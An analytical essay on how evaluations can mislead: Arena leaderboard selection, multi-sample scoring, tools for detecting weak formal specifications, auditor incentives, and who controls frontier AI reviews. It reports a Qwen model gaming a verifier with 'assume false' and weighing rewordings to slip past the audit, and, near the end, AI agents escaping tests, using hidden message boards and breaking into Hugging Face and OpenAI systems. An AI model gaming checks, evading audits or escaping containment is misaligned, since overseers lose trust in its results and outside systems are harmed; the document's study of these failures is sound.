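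Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. The site did not require developers to publish every score, so a company could test many versions and publish only the best result. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with Meta and has its own models in the ranking.

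To see how much this could help, they secretly submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was only statistical noise. That is right, but a developer who publishes its best score benefits from this noise. The margins were roughly 20 points either way. If they are the usual 95% margins, the highest of 27 scores for identical copies would on average be about 20 points above the true score, without any improvement to the model.

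LMArena also said that any developer could submit as many private versions as the site had room for. The Decoder reports that the operators defended testing before release as a legitimate way to find out which version people like best. This is a good reason to allow private tests, since some versions are better than others, but it doesn't justify publishing the winning score, which combines real quality with luck. The site could collect new votes for the chosen version and publish a score based only on those.

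Singh and colleagues recommended a stricter rule that would permanently publish every score and limit each company to testing perhaps three versions at a time. Arena, as the site is now called, updated its policy in April 2026. A developer must now confirm in writing that the model it tests before release is identical to the one it will release, and the site removes the model from the ranking if they differ. A company can still test many versions and release the one with the highest score, which is partly due to luck.

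Companies that take part also receive questions from the site's visitors and can train their models on them. Singh and colleagues trained models with different shares of data from the site. When that share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the models improved little on other tasks. A reader who saw only the first result would think the models had become much better in general.

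### Counting one right answer or sixteen

The same set of answers can produce very different scores under different scoring rules. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that test the same skill in slightly different ways. Each model answered every question six times, and from these answers the researchers calculated several scores:

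| Model | A single answer is right | At least one of 16 answers is right | All 16 answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

Each group has four questions, and each model answered every question four times, for a total of 16 answers per group. The five best models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right, but on average they got all 16 right in only 86% of groups. If a company reported whether its model could solve each kind of problem at least once, almost every model would look perfect.

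The strictest score depends on how many mistakes a model makes and how they are spread out. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were scattered at random, it would get all 16 answers right in about 70% of groups (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). It scores 92.4% because it tends to fail the same few questions every time. Users may find these mistakes easier to handle than scattered ones, because they can discover the weak spots and avoid them.

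Kelly and colleagues made choices that affect the ranking. They counted refusals as failures, because a model has no good reason to refuse a question about coffee mugs. This lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strictest score by 4.4 points. They also kept only questions that at least one of seven models had got wrong. Three of those models came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the questions may be slightly harder for later models from Google and Anthropic. Kelly and most of the other authors work at Google DeepMind, and a Google model marked the answers. When they had an Anthropic model check the answers marked wrong, it flagged only about 3% as possibly acceptable.

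None of these questions concerns safety, but the same arithmetic applies to safety tests. Suppose a model refuses 98% of requests for dangerous instructions, and its failures are random. A user who asks 16 times has a 28% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 0.28). A developer who reports the refusal rate for single requests is reporting the risk only from users who ask once.

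## Can a reviewer tell that a specification is too weak?

A reviewer can tell that a formal specification is too weak only by noticing what it leaves out. Rechecking the proof won't reveal the weakness, because the proof is correct and the verifier accepts it. When a scoring rule is too weak, by contrast, anyone who has the model's answers can score them again under a stricter one.

Sometimes. Reviewers usually check a specification by reading it, which catches some mistakes and misses others. *IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, reports that developers defend this practice because a specification is short compared with the program and its proof. According to Amster and colleagues, the researchers behind one benchmark for verified programming checked their specifications by hand and found about a tenth too weak and another sixth poorly translated from the task. But manual inspection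 missed a flaw in a verified smart contract, a program that handles money on a blockchain. In January 2022 Notional Finance found that the contract allowed double spending. Part of the specification was vacuous, so a faulty program could pass verification.

Several research groups have since built tools that test specifications much as engineers test programs.

### Checks for contradictions and missing constraints

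The simplest test is to check whether the assumptions contradict one another. A reviewer adds the claim "false" to the end of the proof and reruns the verifier. Verification should fail, because nobody can prove a falsehood from consistent assumptions. If it succeeds, the specification is vacuous. This test would expose the ladder specification that required the lowest rung to have height 0 and every rung to have a height of at least 1.

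Silva and colleagues run this test before they certify a specification as strong, but they warn that the verifier can fail to detect a contradiction, so passing is only evidence that the assumptions are consistent. One concrete input that satisfies the precondition would prove that they are.

A second test looks for outputs that the specification doesn't tie to the input, and Goldweber and colleagues built a tool that automates it. The postcondition "the output is in increasing order" mentions only the output, so the tool would warn that a sorting program may ignore its input. The tool needs neither a program nor a proof, so a reviewer can use it before the developer has built anything. It also gives milder warnings when a specification only partly constrains an output.

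Neither test shows how much constraint is enough. A postcondition requiring the sorted list to be no longer than the original mentions the input, but an empty list still satisfies it.

### Changing the specification and keeping the program

Software engineers have long used mutation testing to check how good their tests are. They make a small change to a program and see whether any test fails. If none does, the tests were not checking that part of the program. Goldweber and colleagues apply the idea to specifications. They change the specification slightly, leave the program and its proof alone, and see whether the proof still passes.

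Suppose a sorting specification requires the output to be in increasing order and no longer than the input. The tool might change "no longer than" to "exactly as long as". An ordinary sorting program also meets this stricter condition, so the proof still succeeds. The reviewer learns that the program never loses an item, but that the original specification would allow a program that does. If losing items is unacceptable, the original specification is too weak.

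The tool discards any change that weakens a postcondition, because a program that meets the original must also meet the weaker version. For preconditions, it keeps only the changes that weaken them. If the proof still holds with a weaker precondition, the program works on inputs that the specification excludes, and the developer may have excluded them for no good reason.

If the program still satisfies a stricter version of the specification, that suggests, but doesn't prove, that the original is too weak. The looser wording may be deliberate, for example because the customer doesn't mind if the program drops duplicates. The method can also miss a fault that the program and the specification share. If the specification allows items to be lost and the program does lose them, the program fails the stricter version and the reviewer gets no warning.

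Goldweber and colleagues tested 14 specifications. They wrote six themselves, two contained artificial bugs, and six came from real verified systems, including an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, a logic solver and a formal version of the rules for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. They found ten specification bugs, with at least one in each of the six real systems. Because the researchers chose those systems, the results cannot show how common such bugs are, but all six had passed verification before anyone tested their specifications in this way.

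### Known good and bad behaviour

A reviewer can also test a specification against particular cases. For the input [3, 1, 2], a sorting specification should accept [1, 2, 3] and reject []. Goldweber and colleagues have the reviewer write each expectation as a small proof about the specification. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, the proof that it rejects [] fails, because an empty list counts as ordered.

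That failure could mean either that the specification accepts [] or that the verifier needs more help with the proof. The reviewer can find out which by trying to prove that the specification does accept []. If this proof succeeds, the specification is too weak.

Old bugs are a good source of bad behaviour that a specification should rule out. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to write formal specifications for 500 problems that developers had reported and fixed in open-source Python projects. The agent read the report, the official fix and the project's tests, then wrote a specification and translated both the repaired and the faulty code into a language that a verifier can check. The repaired version had to pass verification and the faulty one had to fail. Ma and colleagues did this separately in three verification languages, and wrote more than one faulty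 version where a fix repaired several behaviours. All 1,709 resulting faulty versions failed.

Ma and colleagues also mutated the repaired programs and kept the specifications unchanged. Across these problems and a second set of larger ones, the verifier rejected 25,163 of 25,457 altered programs and accepted 211. Some of the 211 may be harmless, because a change can affect a value that nobody uses. The researchers had already revised the specifications until they passed such checks, so the results don't show how well a first draft would do.

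### Certificates of strength and weakness

Silva and colleagues' tool, DafnyCert, replaces hints with evidence that anyone can recheck. In DafnyCert, "strong" and "weak" have their technical senses, which depend only on how many outputs a specification allows.

A certificate of strength is a short additional program with a proof:

1. It takes two copies of the same valid input.
2. It calls the original program once on each copy.
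3. It asks Dafny to prove that the two outputs are equal.

When Dafny verifies a call, it uses only the called program's specification, not its code. The proof therefore can't rely on the fact that the original program always gives the same answer to the same input, which would make it trivial. It can use only the fact that the two outputs, y₁ and y₂, satisfy Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂). If Dafny can still prove that y₁ = y₂, the specification admits at most one output for x. The original program's own proof shows that at least one output satisfies the specification.

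The program addPairwise adds each number in a list to the next, so it turns [3, 1, 2] into [4, 3]. Its specification fixes the length of the output and the value of every item. Two lists that agree on both must be identical, though proving this in Dafny takes a few extra lines. If the specification fixed only the length, [0, 0] and [4, 3] would both satisfy it, so it would be impossible to prove that any two outputs satisfying the specification are equal.

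A certificate that a specification is too weak contains a second program that meets the same specification as the original, and a valid input on which the two programs give different outputs. Dafny verifies both programs and then runs them. The one-line program that always returns 0, which replaced the ladder program, came from such a certificate. A failed proof isn't enough to show that a specification is weak, because Dafny may only have needed more help to find the proof.

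DafnyCert finds the second program by mutating the first and keeping any version that still verifies. It then runs each of these versions and the original on up to 200 valid inputs, stopping if their outputs differ. The crudest mutation replaces the whole program with one that returns a default value such as 0. This mutation alone exposed about 69% of a sample of 431 weak specifications.

Running the programs matters because many mutations change a program's text without changing what it does. For 324 programs, DafnyCert could count surviving mutations but could not produce a certificate. Of the 72 with strong specifications, 61 had at least one surviving mutation. A reviewer who took a surviving mutation as proof of a weak specification would have been wrong about all 61.

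Silva and colleagues certified the specifications of 3,910 verified programs from two public collections, 587 as strong and 3,323 as weak. DafnyCert handled 91.3% automatically. An AI agent running Claude Sonnet 5 produced almost all the remaining certificates for about $0.27 each. Nobody has to trust the agent, because a separate checker confirms that the program and specification are unchanged and that the certificate contains no unproved assumptions. The checker then has Dafny check the rest.

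In VeriEquivBench, the collection that includes the ladder program, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong turned out to be weak. This figure covers files with a single program, where it is clear which program the label describes. Silva and colleagues inspected ten specifications that were labelled weak but that DafnyCert certified as strong, and all ten matched their task descriptions. In five of these cases, the version labelled strong had no postcondition. The labels recorded which step of an automatic process had produced each specification, and nobody had checked their accuracy.

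These exercises are short, and industrial programs would be harder to certify. But a label that a person or a model assigns to a specification is a poor substitute for a certificate.

### Translating the specification back into English

A certificate of strength shows that a specification allows only one output, but not that this output is the one the customer requested. Amster and colleagues examined whether specifications match what was requested by comparing formal specifications with the English requirements behind them.

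One study used 180 pairs in which the Dafny specification matched the requirement and 182 in which it did not. Dafny verified the programs in all 182 mismatched pairs, so verification did not reveal any of the mismatches.

The obvious method is to show a language model both texts and ask whether they agree. But the requirement can colour how the model reads the specification. If the customer asked for a sorted list, the model may see a description of sorting even where the specification falls short of one. The tool claimcheck separates the two jobs:

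1. One model reads only the specification and restates it in plain English.
2. A second model, the judge, compares the restatement with the requirement and decides whether they promise the same thing.

For the array program whose specification removes the wrong item, the first model described the result as containing all elements "except the last one". The judge could then easily see the mistake by comparing two short English sentences.

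Amster and colleagues scored each method by averaging the share of faithful pairs it accepted and the share of defective pairs it rejected, so guessing would score about 50%. They also tested mathematical statements in the proof languages Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Across the four languages, claimcheck scored 8.2 to 9.8 percentage points higher than a single call that showed one model both texts.

Part of that gain came from the judge's instructions, which listed common kinds of mismatch and rewrites that don't change a specification's meaning. When the single call received the same list, claimcheck's lead fell to between 4.2 and 6.0 points. Hiding the requirement from the first model also helped. When that model was given the requirement, the judge caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the defective pairs.

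The benefit shrinks as the judge improves. This table gives the scores on the Dafny pairs for a version of claimcheck in which the judge also sees the specification:

| Judge | Single call | Single call with the list | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.0% | 84.0% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75.1% | 80.3% | 81.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 88.9% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4% | 95.6% | 95.3% |

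With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, claimcheck scored within a point of the single call with the list in all four languages. The version that shows the judge only the two English texts did better with Claude Sonnet 4.6, scoring 93.1% on the Dafny pairs, but Amster and colleagues did not try it with the other judges. They cite an earlier comparison on Lean statements that favoured the single call.

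The restatement may still be useful even if the gain disappears, because customers who can't read Dafny can read the restatement. But the judge's verdict is an opinion that nobody can check mechanically. The best version of claimcheck caught 94.5% of the 182 defective Dafny pairs, so it missed about ten. A developer who tried several wordings of a weak specification might well find one that the judge accepts.

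### Paying or instructing an adversary

Another way to test a specification is to try to exploit it. Amster and colleagues describe an earlier system, AlphaVerus, that tries to write a trivial program satisfying each new specification. Its designers added this step because a model rewarded for verified code can learn to write weak specifications.

Ma and colleagues gave the job to four AI auditors, none of which saw the official fix. Each had to produce something concrete, such as a program or an input, and another process then tested it. The auditor looking for weakness, for example, had to write a program that a reader of the problem report would call wrong, and the verifier decided whether it passed. The auditors attacked 3,002 specifications, counting versions of the same problem in different specification languages separately:

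| What the auditor tried to find | No flaw found | Flaw found | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong program that passes | 2,997 | 2 | 2 |
| A case where the specification and the problem report disagree | 3,002 | 0 | 0 |
| An unjustified step between the verified model and the real code | 3,000 | 2 | 0 |
| A way to work out the official fix from the specification | 2,984 | 18 | 0 |

Only the first two rows test whether the specification asks for the right thing. The last row concerns the specification's use as an exam for AI models, since an exam should not contain the answers.

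An audit may find almost nothing because the specifications are excellent or because the audit is poor. Here the low figures are partly a result of the method. When an attack succeeded during construction, Ma and colleagues sent the specification back for revision and kept the attack as a permanent test, so the table mostly describes specifications that had already survived earlier attacks.

They therefore calibrated the audit on 2,000 specifications that had not been through this process, which Claude Opus 4.8 had written while trying to solve the same problems. A stronger model reviewed each one three times without seeing the earlier verdicts, and it rejected 63.6%. The three reviews agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.871, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

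Three reviews by the same model could agree and all be wrong, so the second calibration matters more. Ma and colleagues compared the verdicts with whether Claude's repair passed the project's hidden tests, a result the reviewer never saw. The repair failed 22.3% of the time when the reviewer had rejected the specification and 2.1% of the time when the reviewer had accepted it. The odds of failure were 13.5 times as high after a rejection (95% confidence interval 8.0 to 22.9).

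The audit evidently measured something real, but a rejected specification didn't usually mean a bad repair. The reviewer rejected 58.1% of the specifications even among successful repairs. Claude could fix the code correctly and still specify only part of what the fix had to do.

In a separate experiment, Claude wrote specifications from the problem report and the code alone, and on average 56% passed the audit. Only 3.9% failed because a faulty version of a function they described could pass, but 42.5% failed because they covered too little of the required behaviour, often by leaving out some of the functions that the repair had to change.

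Mutating one function at a time makes it hard to detect that a specification leaves out other functions. If a repair involves three functions and the specification describes only one of them, but does so perfectly, DafnyCert could certify that function's specification as strong. The certificate would not show that the other two were missing.

An adversary can expose weak tests as well as weak proofs. Claude's repairs passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the problems. AI auditors then searched for inputs on which those repairs behaved differently from the official fix, and only 58.2% also passed this check.

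A relying party could pay people to do the same work, as the organisers of the $20,000 contest did for defences against prompt injection. It could offer a prize to anyone who submits a program that meets the published specification but does something the relying party would reject. The verifier could check the first condition at once, but someone would have to judge the second, and a developer in that role could declare every program's behaviour acceptable.

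### An impossible contract and an unproved assumption

An AI system trained to satisfy a verifier can learn to exploit flaws in the specification or the checking rules. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write verified programs and rewarded them largely for what the verifier accepted. A model could game this reward by weakening the specification or by telling the verifier to assume what it was supposed to prove.

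In one recorded case, the model received a contract that no program can meet. For any two whole numbers x and y with y − x greater than 2, the program had to return a whole number z whose square lies strictly between them. If x is 4 and y is 8, z² must be 5, 6 or 7. But 2² = 4 and 3² = 9, so no such z exists. The contract came from a collection of human-written Dafny programs, and the surrounding text suggests it was a classroom exercise about this problem.

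The model, a version of Qwen with 35 billion parameters, wrote a comment explaining that the contract was impossible, followed by the instruction "assume false", which makes Dafny treat a falsehood as true. Any statement can be proved from a falsehood, so Dafny reported that the program met its specification in full.

Ma and colleagues had built an audit that overrules the verifier. It makes two checks:

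- The specification check compares every clause with the original. Changes of layout or comments are allowed, but weakening or deleting a clause is not.
- The proof check searches for instructions that make the verifier accept something without proof.

The proof check found "assume false", and the specification check found that the model had left out another part of the original file. The submission scored −3, below the −1.5 for submitting nothing. Without the audit, it would have scored 3, the maximum.

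The model's reasoning then turned to whether an assumption worded differently would pass, on the premise that the rules named only "assume false". It ran out of space before submitting another attempt. The proof check uses a list of forbidden instructions, so it can catch only those its designers thought to include. Late in training, the audit caught almost no violations on these programs. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models stopped trying to cheat once it no longer helped, but the audit's records would look the same if a model had found a trick missing from the list.

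Models don't always weaken the specifications they are given. In *SWE-PROOF*, Claude Opus 4.8 kept at least 99.9% of the clauses in the specifications it received and almost never altered one in a way that helped it pass. Claude had not been trained on that task with a reward from the verifier, so the two results don't conflict.

The audit of the Qwen model protects a specification from changes by the prover, even if the specification is bad. It did not detect that the contract was impossible, and the model's own comment was more useful to a reviewer on that point. The audit also needs an original specification to compare against. If a developer's AI system writes the specification and the proof together, any weak clause is already in the original, so the comparison will not flag it.

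### When one output is wrong and many are right

Let A(x) be the set of outputs that a specification admits for input x, as before, and let W(x) be the set of outputs that the relying party would accept. DafnyCert tests whether A(x) contains exactly one output, but the relying party needs to know whether every output in A(x) is in W(x). A specification can pass either test and fail the other.

The array specification that removed the wrong item allows exactly one output, so it is strong, but that output is not in W(x). Silva and colleagues found a real case of this among the 218 hand-labelled specifications, where the label was "weak" but DafnyCert certified the specification as strong. Both judgements were correct by their own criteria, because the specification allowed only one behaviour and that behaviour did not match the task description.

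Safety rules, by contrast, often allow a range of acceptable behavior. Mobileye's rule for a dangerously short gap tells the rear car to brake at some minimum rate or harder. If the minimum is 6 m/s², a program that brakes at 6 and another that brakes at 7 both comply. Together they would make a valid certificate of weakness, although nobody would object to either. A developer who removed this supposed weakness by requiring exactly 6 would forbid the car from braking harder in an emergency.

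Therefore, not all of the 3,323 specifications that DafnyCert certified as weak are mistakes. Most of the exercises have one correct answer, so for those the label usually indicates a fault. For a safety rule, the useful part of the certificate is its example of a specific behaviour that the specification allows. The relying party can then decide whether that behaviour is acceptable.

### Who wrote the statement of intent

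Certificates of strength and checks for contradictions need only the specification and the program. The other methods need a separate account of what the system should do, which can be an English requirement, a list of good and bad cases, or the reviewer's own judgement. If the developer also wrote that account, it can have the same omission as the specification.

Suppose the developer of the ladder program described it to customers as "returns a number of extra rungs, never less than zero". A model that restated the postcondition in English would write nearly the same sentence, and the judge would correctly report that the two agree. Similarly, a developer who supplies the bad cases can choose ones the specification already rejects.

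When a specification and its English requirement disagree, comparing them also doesn't show which one is wrong. In 62 of the 182 defective Dafny pairs, the specification was correct and the English requirement was wrong, so a reviewer who always changed the specification would have introduced errors into those 62.

Ma and colleagues had a better starting point in *SWE-PROOF* because the problem reports and tests existed before they wrote any specifications. A relying party could create something similar by writing the plain-language requirement and a set of unacceptable outcomes before it sees the developer's specification. For example, a bank could write "no payment may happen twice" without knowing Dafny.

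### Attackers outside the model

All these methods take the threat model as given. They test what a specification allows within the situations it describes, and a mutation can only change something already there. For the password lock, a reviewer could prove that the door opens only after someone enters a valid password and that every altered program fails. Neither result would reveal that an employee might lend the password to a friend.

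*SWE-PROOF* does test some assumptions about the environment. Its specifications rely on assumptions about how certain existing functions behave, so Ma and colleagues ran the real functions to check them. None of their 25.7 million observations contradicted an assumption in any specification they released. This is good evidence about the surrounding code under the inputs they tried, but little evidence about what happens if an attacker can interfere with the computer itself.

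The specification for the signature smartcards would also pass. A reviewer could show that the card signs the document it receives, that the specification allows only one output for each input, and that its English restatement is accurate. But a virus on the owner's PC could still send the card a different contract from the one the owner meant to sign.

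## Does outside review work when the developer chooses the reviewer and the scope?

A reviewer who notices that a smartcard's specification ignores viruses on the owner's PC will find it harder to report the problem if the card's maker chose the reviewer, pays for the review and has declared PCs out of scope. Vendors of security products have worked under arrangements like this since the 1990s, and economists have tested an alternative on factories in India.

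### Laboratories that compete for vendors' business

Under the Orange Book, government staff evaluated products at public expense. Several European countries later developed ITSEC, a scheme in which vendors paid commercial laboratories to do most of the work, hoping to save public money and encourage competition. The Common Criteria kept this arrangement. In *System Evaluation and Assurance*, Anderson calls the move to vendor-paid evaluation "pernicious" because it gave vendors a reason to shop for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest.

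As safeguards, governments license the laboratories, and a government body considers each laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. A careless laboratory could in principle lose its licence, but in 2012 Murdoch and colleagues knew of none that had. Laboratories with high standards complained that they were losing business.

A vendor can get a flawed product certified by shopping around, even if every laboratory is honest. Suppose a product has a serious flaw, and each of five laboratories independently has a 20% chance of missing it. A vendor that must accept one laboratory's verdict has a 20% chance of getting a certificate. If it can try all five and keep the failures secret, its chance is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67).

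The Ingenico i3300, one of the insecure card terminals that Anderson and colleagues studied, had a demanding specification. The protection profile required a terminal to resist any added device that could record customers' PINs, either by detecting it with high probability or by responding in a way that kept the terminal secure. Yet a criminal could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried unencrypted PINs and card details. The recording device would fit in a compartment at the back of the terminal. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks before the researchers published theirs.

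Murdoch and colleagues tried to find out what had gone wrong, but they could not learn which laboratory had evaluated the terminal or get its report when they asked. Both should be public in a Common Criteria evaluation. A licensed laboratory had done the work for a scheme run by APACS, which represented British banks, and no government certifier had taken part. The threat of losing a licence was therefore empty, because nobody outside the scheme knew which laboratory was responsible.

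Even if bank customers had written that profile themselves, thieves could still have stolen their PINs. A relying party that controls the specification also needs some control over who checks the system against it.

### Reviewers who earn more by finding faults

Anderson describes an American scheme with the opposite incentive. The Department of Energy set up "independent verification and validation" for systems used in nuclear weapons, and NASA later adopted it for crewed space flight. The contractor that checks a system is a competitor of the company that built it, and its pay depends on how many bugs it finds. The government, which relies on the result, controls the process.

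A contractor paid for each bug it finds has no reason to go easy on the developer. But it may report 20 trivial bugs instead of looking for one serious one, unless the client pays more for serious bugs. It also has no reason to question the specification unless the client counts a missing clause as a bug, so the scheme works best for a client that already knows roughly what it wants. Anderson gives no figures on how many more bugs these contractors find than laboratories hired by the vendor.

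### A randomised trial of pollution auditors

The best evidence on hiring and paying reviewers comes from outside computing. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the regulator.

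Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace it.
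- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

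At ordinary plants, auditors reported that only 7% of readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, were above the legal limit. Backchecks at those plants found 59% above it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously close together. This table shows the share that fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it:

| | Auditors' readings | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants | 73% | 19% |
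| Plants in the reform | 39% | 14% |

The reform cut false reporting by about 80% but did not end it. Across all the pollutants, the share of readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit fell from 29% to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the reform, which no longer chose and paid their auditors. Better auditors therefore can't explain the result.

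Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions, but the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because honest reports changed what a plant did only if the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases when the violation was less than one and a half times the limit.

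The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution at the plants in the reform jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries and that backcheckers might start colluding with auditors if the reform lasted longer.

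### What the trial can and cannot say about specifications

The trial's lesson about incentives probably applies to anyone who checks a product against a fixed standard. A laboratory testing card terminals is in much the same position as an auditor measuring smoke. A second laboratory could repeat a random fifth of the first laboratory's tests.

But in Gujarat the regulator had already set the limit at 150 milligrams of particulates per cubic metre, so the auditors didn't have to decide what it should be, and backcheckers could measure the same chimney again. If two reviewers disagree about whether a specification should cover viruses on the owner's PC, no measurement will settle the matter.

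A relying party could still check how good its reviewers are at noticing omissions. Anderson describes a method in which someone plants errors in a program before testers examine it. If the testers find 70 of 100 planted errors and 70 unplanted ones, they have probably found about 70% of the unplanted errors too, so around 30 remain. A regulator could similarly delete clauses from a specification it considered sound and count how many deletions a reviewer noticed. Anderson warns that the estimate is almost always too optimistic, because real errors differ from planted ones. The omission of a clause that nobody has thought of would be especially hard to imitate.

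Honest reviewers also can't make up for a scope that leaves out the main danger. In the persuasion game, the developer already has to report its test results truthfully, so adding an honest reviewer to run the same test changes nothing.

A government can also choose a poor scope. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the American advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

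### Who decides what for frontier AI

For the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, five decisions affect how much a review is worth. In late 2026 developers still make most of them:

| Decision | Who usually makes it | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| How much danger is too much | The developer, in its own framework | The European Commission can restrict a model's sale |
| Which tests to run | The developer | Government institutes choose the tests they run themselves |
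| What a reviewer may see | The developer | The Commission can carry out its own evaluations |
| Who does the review | The developer, by invitation | Government bodies can act as reviewers |
| What the public learns | The developer, which can remove confidential material | California requires developers to publish their frameworks |

California's SB 53 deliberately leaves AI developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives government bodies power to check what they say. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. AI changes so quickly that rules written too early might be ineffective and hard to remove, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. The companies also hold much of the expertise. New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar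 to California's.

Checking a company against its own framework can show that it broke a promise, but not that the promise was too weak. Supporters can reply that the law is meant to produce evidence for stricter rules later. Singer and colleagues say the law should not be the last step, and that California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate AI. The pool of experts is small. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined a California state agency, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

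The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other systems.

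The scope of the law may limit those investigations. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible for the July attack was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. If the lawyers are right, European regulators would have little power over a model like that until its developer decided to sell it.

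### The terms that developers offer

Anthropic and OpenAI both invite outsiders to examine their work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to give outside teams "employee-like access". *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that these teams would verify whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments. Reviewers would get far more information than most laboratories do, but the company would still write the commitments they check.

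Critics doubt that inviting outside reviewers is enough. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find problems but "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." She wants measurement standards, a way to report failed checks outside the company, and a duty to fix what testers find. The Gujarat trial supports the case for a duty to fix problems, since plants cleaned up mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

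### Seven questions about an incident at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face is the most detailed public example of what a developer will accept from an outside reviewer. On 28 July 2026, METR published a list of questions that outsiders should ask after an AI system misbehaves. The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions on METR's list, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide it.

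OpenAI added the seventh question, which was whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR concluded that it had. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets could not be attacked in the permitted way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The question was reasonable, though the answer also places some of the responsibility on the design of the test.

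The scope left out much of what METR had wanted to know. The Decoder describes what METR said beforehand that a full investigation would need:

| What METR wanted | What it got |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | It could use one of the two models, but OpenAI had deactivated the one mainly responsible |
| Complete records of the agents' actions | About 1,300 records, which OpenAI had selected by searching for certain terms |
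| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| To learn whether training had caused the behaviour | Out of scope |
| To judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work | Out of scope |

METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Its staff spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI sought outside advice on improving its safeguards, but from advisers it had engaged itself, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

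OpenAI also set the dates the review covered, from 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, point out that an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. A review that started from 26 June could not cover why nobody had stopped it then. OpenAI had publicly disclosed the earlier activity, but no outsider got to examine it.

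Within those limits, METR could check how complete its data was. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 records, chosen because they contained signs of the break-in. METR pointed out the gaps and received many more. It then picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and searched its collection for the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Any reviewer who depends on a developer for data could run a similar check.

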